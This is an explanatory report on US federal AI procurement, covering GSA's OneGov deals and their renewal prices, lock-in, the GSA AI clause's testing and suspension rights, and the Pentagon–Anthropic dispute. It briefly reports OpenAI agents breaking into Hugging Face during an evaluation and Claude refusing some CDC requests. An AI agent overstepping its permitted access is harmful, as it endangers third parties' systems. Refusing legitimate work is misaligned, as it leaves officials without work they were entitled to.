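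Deals for actual products have followed. In October 2025 the Ministry of Justice agreed to give ChatGPT Enterprise to about 2,500 staff. In early 2026 the government chose Anthropic to help build an assistant for job seekers on GOV.UK, its main public website. The assistant would probably be harder to move to another vendor than the chat accounts, because it is a custom-built public service.

The sequence gives departments a chance to avoid the NHS's early mistakes with Palantir. They can hold a tender before staff come to rely on one product, and write testing and audit rights into the contract while rivals are still competing for it. The companies cooperate voluntarily on security, which may make such rights seem unnecessary at the time. If that cooperation ended after a department had built a service around one model, the department would have only the rights in its contract.

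## What happened when the promotional prices ran out?

OpenAI's and Anthropic's one-dollar deals ended in the autumn of 2026, and both companies now charge agencies discounted, usage-based rates. These renewals are the first test of whether the one-dollar price locked agencies in. The new rates offer little evidence that it did, but one large department has said that only Claude can meet its needs.

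### From a dollar to a discount

GSA announced the replacement for the ChatGPT deal on 10 September, three weeks before the deal expired. OpenAI would sell agencies usage at half price for 27 months, starting on 1 October. It also waived a licence fee, normally $15 per user per month, according to OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026). State, local and tribal governments got the same offer.

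Neither Anthropic nor Google had announced a renewal plan by then, as Will (2026) noted in *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*. Agencies planning the next year's spending therefore knew OpenAI's discount but not what Anthropic or Google would charge.

Anthropic first extended its one-dollar price by a month, to 31 October (Will, 2026, *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*). Four days before that deadline, it announced a 40% discount on Claude Enterprise, Claude for Government and its API. Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) estimates that this will save the government $1 billion, which implies that the company expects about $1.5 billion in government revenue after the discount.

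Google has kept its price at 47 cents per agency by extending the offer twice. The first extension ran out on Sunday 15 November, and GSA's website did not show the second until two days later, as Will (2026) reported in *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*. According to FedScoop, Google's reseller, Carahsoft, had told customers they would have to renew "at a per user price". Google may therefore not follow its rivals in charging by usage.

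| Vendor | Price in late November 2026 | Runs until |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 50% off usage | December 2028 |
| Anthropic | 40% off usage | January 2029 |
| Google | $0.47 per agency | February 2027 |
| xAI | $0.42 per agency | March 2027 |
| Perplexity | $0.25 per agency | March 2027 |

### Do the new terms make it easier to leave?

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic requires a minimum purchase. An agency can stop using ChatGPT halfway through the 27 months and owe nothing more, so the contract itself adds almost nothing to the cost of switching. The agency would still have to pay to retrain staff and rebuild its AI agents.

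Charging by usage also makes it cheaper to keep a second vendor. With no licence fee or minimum, a spare ChatGPT account costs nothing until someone uses it. An agency therefore has less reason to cancel it than agencies had to cancel rival security products after Microsoft's free upgrade.

Bot Mutiny's *GSA OneGov Agreement With OpenAI* (2026), a post on an AI news blog, lists three further terms from the summary on GSA's OneGov page:

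- Most-favoured pricing. Such a term normally obliges a seller to match any better price it gives a comparable customer. It would make it harder for OpenAI to charge agencies more because they are dependent, though a lot depends on which customers count as comparable. It can also discourage a seller from offering anyone a special discount, since it would have to offer the same to others.
- Usage and savings data. OpenAI must give these to GSA, which could then see where dependence is growing before it next negotiates. But the figures come from the vendor, so GSA would need records of its own to check them.
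- A one-year checkpoint "to assess progress". GSA could use it to raise complaints, or to ask for tests that it did not think of in 2026. The published terms do not include a right to reopen the contract at that point.

GSA's news release left out all three, and Anthropic's announcement does not mention similar terms for Claude.

The OpenAI deal fixes the discount but not the price, although GSA called it "stable, discounted pricing". If OpenAI doubled its list price, an agency would pay the old full price for its half-price tokens. Competition for commercial customers should limit such increases, because OpenAI would have to charge those customers more too. Competition gives agencies less protection against a new model that uses more tokens to do the same job.

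GSA says OneGov does not create lock-in, because agencies remain free to choose their products and must still follow the usual competition rules when they order. This addresses complaints about the rules but leaves out the cost of switching vendors.

### What might a 10,000-person agency pay?

The annual cost of a usage-based deal is:

cost = millions of tokens used × list price per million × (1 − discount)

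The announcements of the new deals do not give a list price per token, so the estimates below use an assumed average of $5 per million tokens, across the text a model reads and the text it writes. OpenAI's discount brings that down to $2.50. The estimates also use an assumed working year of 240 days and invented amounts of use.

| Use | Assumption | Tokens per year | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
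| Chat | 4,000 staff have 10 exchanges a day, at 3,000 tokens each | 28.8 billion | $72,000 |
| An agent that processes applications | 1 million applications a year, at 200,000 tokens each | 200 billion | $500,000 |
| Agents that staff direct | 1,000 staff give an agent five tasks a day, at 2 million tokens each | 2.4 trillion | $6 million |

An agency that uses only the chat window would pay $72,000 instead of one dollar, or $18 a year per user. The waived licence fee would have cost the same agency $1.8 million.

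An agency that did all three would pay about $6.6 million, and more than nine-tenths of that would be for agents directed by a tenth of its staff. Agents use so many tokens because they work in steps, and at each step the model may reread its instructions, the files and the record of earlier steps. Forty steps at 50,000 tokens each use 2 million tokens. With Anthropic's smaller discount and the same list price, the total would be about $7.9 million.

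These estimates could easily be several times too high or too low. A list price of $10 would double them. Vendors often charge less for text that a model has recently read, which would lower the cost of agents most. The large cost gap between chat and agents would probably remain under any realistic assumptions.

The analyst firm Gartner has warned that usage-based pricing makes costs hard to predict, partly because vendors do not clearly explain how they count and bill tokens. Tracy Woo of Forrester, another analyst firm, wrote that "a small group of power users" can account for much of the bill. FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026) cites both warnings. GSA advises agencies to limit their usage and review it regularly, and OpenAI has promised buyers spending controls and usage estimates.

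Neither agency in the example has much leverage to demand safety work. The one that uses only the chat window could leave fairly easily, but no vendor would spend $1 million on extra tests to keep a $72,000 customer. The one that runs many AI agents is worth keeping, but it would find leaving much harder. GSA could get around this by making one demand on behalf of many chat-only agencies, which together would be worth far more to the vendor.

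### What did agencies do?

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) is the only agency whose renewal plans are public in any detail. On 19 October, 12 days before the one-dollar deal ended, it gave notice that it intended to buy Claude from Anthropic without a competition. It called the purchase a "limited continuity of services award" to cover the period until it could hold one. According to FedScoop's *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* (2026), HHS described Claude as the only tool that could meet its needs, which included chat, drafting, summaries and data analysis.

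Jessica Tillipman, the procurement scholar, told FedScoop that the notice looked like an admission of dependence. She pointed out that HHS was describing fairly general chatbot services. Wanting to avoid the pain of switching, she said, was "not a normal justification" for skipping a competition. She added that if switching had become too difficult or expensive, HHS had negotiated poorly despite the warnings.

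HHS had alternatives to Claude and had done without it before. It had introduced ChatGPT a couple of months before it gave Claude to all its staff in December 2025 (FedScoop, *HHS rolls out Claude departmentwide*). In March 2026, during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, HHS switched Claude off and told staff to move their work to its other approved AI tools (Fierce Biotech, *HHS bans Claude AI tool*). GSA announced in April that it was restoring Anthropic's products (Wiley Connect, *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*).

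An employee of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which is part of HHS, said the decision to switch Claude off would "basically wipe out 18 months of efforts", according to NOTUS's *HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic’s Claude*. Even so, the FDA began moving Elsa, its own chatbot, from Claude to Google's Gemini. A custom tool like Elsa should be harder to move than an ordinary chat account, so HHS could probably have replaced Claude if it had been willing to accept the disruption.

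The notice is therefore good evidence that HHS faced a switching cost, but weaker evidence of lock-in, because HHS may have preferred Claude. Some of the wording may be a formality, since a department that skips a competition has to explain why only one supplier is suitable. FedScoop could not tell from the notice exactly which agreements the award would continue, and neither HHS nor Anthropic answered its questions.

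HHS published the notice eight days before Anthropic announced its new discount. Telling a supplier that no other will do weakens the buyer's bargaining position. HHS was partly protected because GSA was negotiating for all agencies, and any agency can get the 40% discount. But HHS had no similar protection if it wanted something GSA had not asked for, such as its own tests of each new model.

HHS plans to follow the interim award with a competition to choose several AI vendors. In 2023, the NHS also paid Palantir to continue its service for a year, and Palantir then won the tender. HHS will be in a stronger position if more than one vendor wins and HHS staff can do the same work with each.

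No public list shows which other agencies renewed, dropped a tool or settled on a single vendor. No agency has published a cap on its use or said how the new prices affected its budget. Each agency has to pay for its own ChatGPT orders under the new deal, according to OpenAI, so some may have cut back quietly. Bot Mutiny found no data on orders at the end of October, a month after the OpenAI deal was due to start.

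The vendors' own figures show growth. Anthropic said on 27 October that about 500 federal, state and local organisations used Claude, and that use in federal civilian agencies had grown about 20-fold in a year. But that growth started from a low base, since HHS had not yet given Claude to its whole workforce, and nearly all of it came before the price change, when Claude cost a dollar. The same measure a year from now would be much more informative.

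Staff may also keep using a tool after their agency drops it. In a Thomson Reuters study cited by FedScoop, 27% of government professionals said they used AI tools that their organisation had not approved. Such use would weaken a safety demand, because the agency could cancel its contract and still be exposed to the model's faults, with no contractual rights over it.

### Did the government ask for anything on safety?

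The publicly known conditions of the OpenAI deal mainly protect data. GSA said the agreement included its AI terms and conditions "to help safeguard government data". According to Fox Business' *Trump admin partners with OpenAI to equip federal employees*, a deal document also allowed access only to systems that FedRAMP had authorised, but FedRAMP does not check how a model behaves. Neither GSA's announcement nor OpenAI's mentions evaluations of the model or a right to demand changes to it.

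GSA had an obvious reason to ask for more. In July 2026, about two months before the deal, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. GSA could have asked for a full incident report, or for evidence that agents working inside a government network could not do the same. GSA's announcement does not mention the break-in, and there is no public record that GSA or any other agency asked OpenAI for anything because of it.

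OpenAI instead expanded the government's access to its cybersecurity tools. Every verified government body can now use Daybreak Blue, a service for defending computer networks, at half price. They can also apply for Daybreak Red, which helps with advanced work such as checking whether a security flaw can be exploited. Agencies have good reasons to want both, but the offer makes it more important to know how well OpenAI can control its agents.

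GSA's apparent silence may have a simpler explanation than dependence. Its announcements of the 2025 deals did not mention a right to test the models either, and agencies had barely started using the models at that point. Officials may also have thought that an accident during an evaluation had little to do with the ChatGPT that agencies use, or they may have raised the accident privately. Blaming dependence would require evidence that officials wanted to make a demand but held back because agencies could not do without ChatGPT.

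The renewal was a good time for GSA to ask for safety commitments, whatever its reason for not asking. OpenAI wanted a deal that would open a much larger market, and Google was still offering Gemini for 47 cents. Agencies can still stop buying from OpenAI, but GSA has already given it the government-wide agreement until the end of 2028.

### Lock-in or competition?

OpenAI does not seem to be charging dependent agencies extra, at least through the discount. A city government that has never used ChatGPT gets the same 50% discount as a federal department that has relied on it for a year. Comparing new and existing customers in this way is more useful than looking at the rise from one dollar. A vendor that had been selling below cost would have to raise its price even if every customer could leave easily, so the rise is not evidence of lock-in.

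That fits the competition account better, as do the lack of a minimum purchase and Google's decision to keep its price at 47 cents. But it does not rule out lock-in, because OpenAI has to keep its shared price low to attract new public-sector users, even if some agencies would pay more, and vendors may expect to earn their money later, as agencies move from chat to agents. Google's extensions fit both accounts, because they give agencies a cheap alternative for another few months and give their staff more time to get used to Gemini.

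HHS is the best evidence for the lock-in account so far, but it is one department making what it says is a temporary purchase. Overall, the renewals suggest that competition has held down prices, but they don't show how many agencies could leave their vendors. The evidence should improve in early 2027, when the Google, xAI and Perplexity offers are due to end. If agencies that now pay Google 47 cents face a large bill in March and stay, it will matter whether they first compared Gemini with ChatGPT and Claude.

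## What safety rights do US contracts now give the government?

GSA now requires its contracts for AI tools to let the government test the models it buys. The requirement is part of the GSA AI clause, which took effect on 19 October 2026, more than a year after the first one-dollar deals. The clause covers chatbots, AI agents and other products in which a large language model is an important feature and handles government data.

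GSA published two drafts before the final policy. The first, in March 2026, covered AI systems of every kind and alarmed the industry. The second, in June, covered only language models and gave vendors more protection. GSA issued the final version at the end of September as a "class deviation" from its regulations. The deviation works as policy until GSA withdraws it or makes it permanent through formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*).

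The March terms in the table come from GSA's draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The June terms come mainly from *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, a detailed comparison of the two drafts by Holland & Knight lawyers Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026).

| Term | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | All AI systems | Language models that process government data, except in common products such as word processors | Language-model products that the government buys, including AI document tools |
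| Automated tests by the government | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Notice of weaker guardrails or worse performance | Within seven days | Within seven days | Within seven days |
| Time to try a new model before losing the old one | 30 days, or 15 for minor versions | A minimum trial period, plus 30 days' notice | 30 days, or 15 for minor versions |
| Suspending use | Until the vendor fixes performance problems | Until the vendor fixes performance problems | At any time |
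| Vendor's liability for decommissioning costs | All reasonable costs | Capped, with the percentage left blank | Up to 25% of the order |

### Testing a model

An agency can now run automated tests on the product its staff use, with the same setup they use. It can test for bias, truthfulness, safety and anything else it chooses. A benefits agency could give its AI assistant 1,000 old applications whose correct outcomes it knows, and count how often the assistant invents a rule. If the agency uses an AI agent, it could order the agent to stop halfway through a task and record whether it stops.

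Both drafts let the government keep its questions and methods secret. This makes the results more reliable, because a vendor that knew the questions could train its model to answer them well.

GSA weakened vendors' duty to help with testing. The March version required vendors to provide tools that let the government run its tests automatically. The final clause requires only "best efforts", according to Zava (2026) in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, a guide for companies that want similar terms. Zava recommends trying the tools during a pilot, because a demonstration on a separate copy of the model would not show how the real product behaves.

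The right to test covers a finished product with its safeguards switched on. An agency that asks this product how to break into a network may learn only that a filter blocks the question. The vendor can refuse to supply a version without the filter.

The vendor can also refuse to let the government test a model before release, so the government would need another arrangement for such tests. White House officials said in August that the government would review closed models for security risks (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*).

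The closest provision in the clause is a trial period when a vendor replaces a model that an agency already uses. The vendor must make "reasonable efforts" to offer the new model alongside the old one, so the agency can repeat its tests before it has to switch. The new model may already be on sale to other customers by then.

Vendors may also have given up very little by agreeing to this. Zava points out that on 30 September Anthropic told developers it would retire one of its Claude models on 30 November, and recommended a replacement. That was 61 days' notice, about twice the trial period in the clause.

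An agency that buys a model through another company has weaker rights. A contractor that does not control the model only has to pass on the developer's retirement notice within five business days and make best efforts to provide the new model when it becomes available.

### Inspecting a vendor's records

The most useful record the government can demand is a notice that a product has become less safe. A vendor must notify the government within seven days if it finds that a material change has weakened the product's guardrails or made the product more biased or less accurate. The notice must describe the change, the reason for it, how the vendor evaluated it and what harm the vendor found.

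The seven days start when the vendor identifies the problem, which could be months after staff began using the changed model. A vendor that monitors its models poorly may never have anything to report. An agency that runs its own tests every month could catch such a vendor, so the reporting and testing rights are more useful together.

Agencies can also demand documents. Under the March draft, these covered a vendor's testing methods, its product's known biases and limitations, and anything else the government needed to judge the product's risks. But the draft required only "existing commercial documentation or disclosures", so vendors did not have to write anything new. In June GSA added that vendors need not disclose source code, model weights or trade secrets. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and researchers who have them can study the model much more closely than those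 who can only ask it questions.

For AI agents, the final clause requires a summary of what the system did, including the sources it retrieved and which model handled each step. An official investigating a wrongly rejected application could use the summary to find the step that failed. The requirement covers only what the product already records, and GSA warns in the clause that the summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning".

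All this falls well short of the NHS's right to inspect Palantir's system and interview its staff. GSA did not ask for anything like that even in March, when its demands were broadest. An agency can ask to see a vendor's training records or unpublished safety evaluations, but the vendor can refuse.

The seven-day notice clause would probably not have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in to its government customers. The clause covers changes to the service that the government buys, and the break-in happened during OpenAI's own evaluation.

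### Changing or stopping a model

The government can require a vendor to tell it about a dangerous fault, and it can stop using the product, but it cannot order the vendor to fix the fault. The March draft required vendors to set up a formal channel for agencies to "request system modifications or enhancements", but did not require them to grant the requests. In June, GSA required vendors to describe any "rollback actions" (ways of returning to an earlier version) when they gave notice of a change, but describing a rollback is much easier than carrying one out for a single customer.

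The final clause makes it easier to suspend a product, because an agency can now do so at any time. Both drafts allowed suspension until the vendor had dealt with "performance issues", so the agency and vendor could disagree about whether there was an issue and whether the vendor had dealt with it.

The new prices make suspension a bigger threat. Suspending a one-dollar product costs the vendor nothing, while the heavy user in the earlier example, which spends about $6.6 million a year, would withhold about $550,000 for each month of suspension. But an agency with no minimum purchase could stop using the product anyway, so the right to suspend matters more where an agency has committed to spend a fixed amount.

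An agency can also end the contract for cause and make the vendor pay part of the cost of removing the product. This matters for lock-in because it moves some of the switching cost from the agency to the vendor. The most that the vendor has to pay is:

vendor's maximum liability = 25% × value of the order

If each order covers a year's use, the heavy user could recover up to about $1.6 million. If switching cost it $3 million, all of which counted as a decommissioning cost, it would pay only about $1.4 million itself, so it could credibly threaten to leave over a fault that cost it $2 million. The agency that only uses the chat window, at $72,000 a year, could recover at most $18,000. An agency that gets Gemini for 47 cents could recover about 12 cents.

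The promotional price therefore makes this protection almost worthless to the agencies that still have it. GSA could have avoided this by setting the cap as a fixed sum or a share of the commercial list price.

The liability has other limits. In March it applied only if the vendor broke GSA's rules on truthful and politically neutral answers, so a vendor whose agent deleted an agency's files would have owed nothing under it. In June GSA added a requirement that the vendor first receive written notice and fail to fix the problem. If a vendor refuses a test that the contract never promised, the agency can't end the contract for cause on that basis. The payment makes an agency's existing rights cheaper to enforce but doesn't add to them.

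Data export should also make it easier to switch vendors. The March draft required vendors to provide tools for exporting conversations, uploaded documents and custom knowledge bases in open formats, with enough structure to rebuild them in another system. Letson and colleagues found this requirement largely unchanged in June. It would make saved projects easier to move between chatbots, but staff would still have to get used to a new tool, and a customised version of a closed model would still be useless without the vendor's underlying model.

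The final clause also requires the vendor to delete the government's data, including any customised weights, at the end of the contract. Before then, an agency has to check that its export works.

### Using leverage to remove a vendor's limits

A government can also use its bargaining power to loosen a model's restrictions. In March GSA proposed a licence to use AI systems for "any lawful Government purpose". It also proposed that a system "must not refuse" a request because of the vendor's "discretionary policies".

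Vendors limit their models mainly by training them to refuse some requests and by surrounding them with filters, instructions and usage rules. GSA said its ban on refusals would not require vendors to retrain a model or alter its weights. Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026) therefore suggests that GSA was aiming at the filters and other guardrails.

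There is a reasonable case for such a ban, because a public-health agency might need information about a dangerous pathogen that a vendor's filter blocks for everyone. Ramsden and Loring (2026), in *The General Services Administration's LLM Rewrite Shifts the Problem to Implementation*, describe the aim as getting what the government pays for without interference from a vendor's commercial or political calculations. But they doubt that vendors could comply without changing the model, because many safeguards are part of how it behaves.

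The ban could also have stopped a vendor from blocking legal uses of its model that it considers dangerous. The March draft would have required vendors to report any weakening of their guardrails, but it would also have barred them from applying many of those guardrails to government requests.

GSA published this draft soon after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over similar terms. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* argues that GSA was turning the Pentagon's demand into a standard term for every AI vendor.

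GSA then retreated, at least partly. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, report that in June it removed the "any lawful" wording and limited the licence to the purposes and work defined in each contract or order. An agency could still write a very broad purpose into its order, but the vendor would see that wording before accepting.

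GSA probably dropped the ban on refusals, but the evidence is not conclusive. Letson and colleagues wrote that the ban was still in the June draft, as did Ramsden and Loring. But the law firm Wiley, in *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026), wrote that GSA had removed it. Will doesn't mention a ban in her detailed account of the final clause, and she probably would have if such a controversial term had survived.

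Any surviving ban would override a vendor's own rules. Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) explains that the clause takes precedence over conflicting policies and terms of service.

### "Unbiased" AI

GSA's most detailed demands about how models behave came from politics rather than safety. A July 2025 executive order on "woke AI" requires agencies to buy only models that follow "unbiased AI principles". GSA's March draft turned these into two rules. A system had to be truthful and admit when reliable information was incomplete, and it had to be politically neutral, without favouring "ideological dogmas such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion".

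The draft also required vendors to supply the information agencies needed for the AI impact assessments required by the White House budget office, which sets AI policy for agencies. Vendors also had to make commercial efforts to follow, when asked and as far as possible, any AI directives the office issued during the contract. A future administration could have used that term to introduce new safety or political requirements without renegotiating each contract.

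In June GSA made the neutrality rule more specific. Vendors could not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model through training data, later adjustments or the instructions that shape its answers.

The final clause dropped most of this. Vendors must now use "reasonable efforts" to make their models accurate, objective and clear about uncertainty. This still helps safety because false or overconfident answers can lead an official to make a harmful decision.

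Jessica Tillipman, the procurement scholar who has warned about the promotional deals, responded to the change with "Hallelujah". She told FedScoop that the change reflected "how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually", and that GSA could do only so much while the order remained in force. Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, reports that vendors must still provide documents and testing methods related to the principles on request. The government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content".

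That phrase worries Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. She supports testing for bias but says "ideological content" could mean very different things to different people. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, also a digital-rights group, considers the final text a significant improvement but thinks an official could still use the accuracy rule to "force the hand of a vendor".

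An agency that can suspend a product at any time, after a secret test of its own design, has a lot of power to demand safety. It could use the same power to make a vendor change a model's political answers. Such pressure would be harder to hide if the agency published its test results, even without the questions.

### Does the clause cover the one-dollar deals?

The clause did not automatically apply to existing OneGov deals. Contracting officers may add it to older contracts but don't have to. GSA planned a 6 November update that would add it to the Multiple Award Schedule contracts that cover most OneGov orders. Ramsden and Loring expected sellers to have 60 days to accept it, or until early January 2027 if GSA kept to its timetable.

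The xAI and Perplexity deals end in March 2027, so the clause may apply to them only in their last few months. GSA announced OpenAI's new deal on 10 September, before it issued the final clause, so the AI terms in that deal may have come from a draft.

An agency that runs its own copy of Llama has no contract with Meta that could include the clause, so it has no contractual right to a warning from Meta.

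No agency has publicly reported running an assessment under the clause. One could have done so quietly, since the government can keep its methods secret and decide whether to share the results with the vendor.

### Did a year of cheap AI weaken GSA's position?

Cheap AI does not appear to have quickly eroded the government's leverage. GSA announced the first deals in 2025 without mentioning any right to test the models. In 2026, after agencies had spent a year using them, it wrote that right into its standard terms. Vendors kept doing business with it. Anthropic announced its new discount eight days after the clause took effect, and Google extended its 47-cent offer in November.

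The vendors had good reason to accept the safety terms because their promotional prices were ending and they wanted the paid contracts that would follow. The NHS had similar leverage when it got better terms from Palantir during the 2023 tender. The safety terms were also fairly cheap to meet, because letting a customer test a finished product costs far less than opening a model to outside experts before release or fixing every fault a customer finds.

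GSA also made concessions. It received more than 75 comments over the summer, many of them critical. Palantir told GSA to withdraw the proposal, arguing that it was irrational to hold a company responsible for another company's model. Nvidia warned that developers of open models could not meet the obligations because they might never handle government data. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, which represents companies that sell to the government, said in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that contractors could not guarantee a model's neutrality or force a developer to disclose a model's intermediate steps.

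GSA responded by limiting most duties to companies that handle government data and requiring only "best efforts" from contractors when they vet their AI suppliers. A spokesperson said the agency had been "highly collaborative" and had tried to "improve commercial workability". The Alliance for Digital Innovation, a trade group, saw many improvements but said some terms could still discourage technology companies from selling to the government.

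Agencies' dependence on vendors does not explain these concessions well. The objections that FedScoop reported came from vendors, trade groups and civil-liberties groups, not from agencies worried about losing their chatbots. In the GCC High review, by contrast, the Justice Department argued Microsoft's side. Some companies warned that they might sell to the government outside GSA's contracts, but they could make that threat whether or not agencies depended on them.

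GSA still has to put the clause through a formal rulemaking, with another round of public comments. By then, agencies will have had longer to build AI agents and get used to particular tools. If some ask GSA to soften the testing or suspension rights so they can keep a product, that will be much stronger evidence that dependence has weakened the government's position.

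## What did the Anthropic dispute show about leaving a vendor?

In February 2026 the Pentagon decided to stop using Claude, the AI model its classified systems relied on. Removing it took about seven months. This is the best test so far of whether a government can drop an AI vendor it depends on. But the Pentagon's reliance grew out of paid contracts, and Anthropic's one-dollar offer was for civilian agencies, Congress and the courts, so the case doesn't show whether low prices create dependence.

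### How the dispute began

American defence and intelligence agencies started using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms. One was Palantir's Maven Smart System, which the military uses to sort and analyse intelligence. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

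Anthropic let the military use Claude for purposes it forbade to ordinary customers, including offensive cyber operations. But it banned two uses: mass surveillance of Americans, and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could pick and attack a target without a human decision.

In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal for staff. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every Pentagon AI contract.

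On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to agree. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier on national security grounds. Alternatively, he might treat Claude as essential rather than dangerous, and use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply it without the limits.

Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using its technology, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. The Pentagon made the designation formal on 3 March, under two laws. On 5 March it gave its offices 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products.

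### What each side argued

The government argued that a company should not decide how the armed forces use a tool, as long as the use is lawful. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic, feared that the company's limits might stop Claude from working in the middle of an operation. He said Anthropic had suggested that the military could call the company in real time to ask for an exception. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. Media reports identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

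Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. Anthropic denied that it could interfere with an operation. Once the military had installed a copy of Claude, the company could not see the prompts, change the model or shut it down. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to the operation its executive had asked about, and repeatedly offered to help the military move to another supplier.

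The government had a stronger point about future versions, because the military would want newer models and each would come with whatever behaviour Anthropic had trained into it. But the Pentagon and its cloud providers tested every new Claude model before approving it, without Anthropic's supervision, and the Pentagon could keep using the old model until the new one passed. Civilian agencies lack that right even under the GSA AI clause.

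The government also pointed out that Claude had refused some officials' requests. In 2025, Claude refused prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to fix the problem, so in that case a customer got a model's behaviour changed by asking.

### Two courts disagreed

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's orders on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had punished the company for criticising it in public. Her evidence included an email Michael sent Amodei the day after the formal designation, in which he wrote "we are very close here" about a new contract.

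On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the second designation by two votes to one. The majority in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) found that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk.

| | California ruling | Appeals ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose a supply-chain risk under the law | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
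| Did Anthropic pose one? | No | Yes |
| Why did the Pentagon exclude Anthropic? | Largely because of its public criticism | Because it refused a contract term |
| Effect | Blocks the government-wide ban and the first designation | Keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain |

The judges disagreed partly because the two laws are worded differently. The appeals court said a supplier's motives did not matter under the broader law, and that it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower one. But the judges also drew opposite conclusions about why the Pentagon acted.

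The two courts also treated AI's unpredictability differently. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao, who later joined the majority, called Claude "a fundamental black box" at the May hearing. Lin noted that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier in itself than any other black-box model. If unpredictability alone justified exclusion, the Pentagon could exclude any AI vendor it stopped trusting.

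Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought the law was aimed at sabotage and deception rather than at a contractor that openly enforces limits on its product. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between agreeing to Hegseth's demands and becoming a "national security threat".

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, because the court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases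 since 2018.

### How long the military took to switch

The military reportedly kept using Claude in its operations in Iran after the designation. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) cites Washington Post reports that Claude was proposing targets there through Maven. The Post also reported that commanders depended on Claude so heavily that, if Anthropic told the military to stop using it, the administration would use "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready.

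When a customer depends on a supplier, the supplier usually has bargaining power because it can withhold the product. Anthropic had no technical way to withhold the copies the military already had. The military could keep using them while it looked for a replacement, and Anthropic's remaining bargaining power came from its ability to withhold newer versions.

In early June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved off Claude, and that Maven had moved "months ago". He expected to finish that month, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). If both accounts are right, the military replaced Claude in Maven in the summer, perhaps four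 or five months after Hegseth's order.

The BBC reported on 5 October, about a month after the deadline, that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools altogether (republished by Prensa Libre as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, 2026). *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026) attributes the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude.

Officials say the military lost nothing by switching. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said the change had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Both have reasons to play down any trouble, since Michael helped start the dispute and Palantir sells Maven. Nobody has published an independent comparison of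 how well the system worked before and after the switch.

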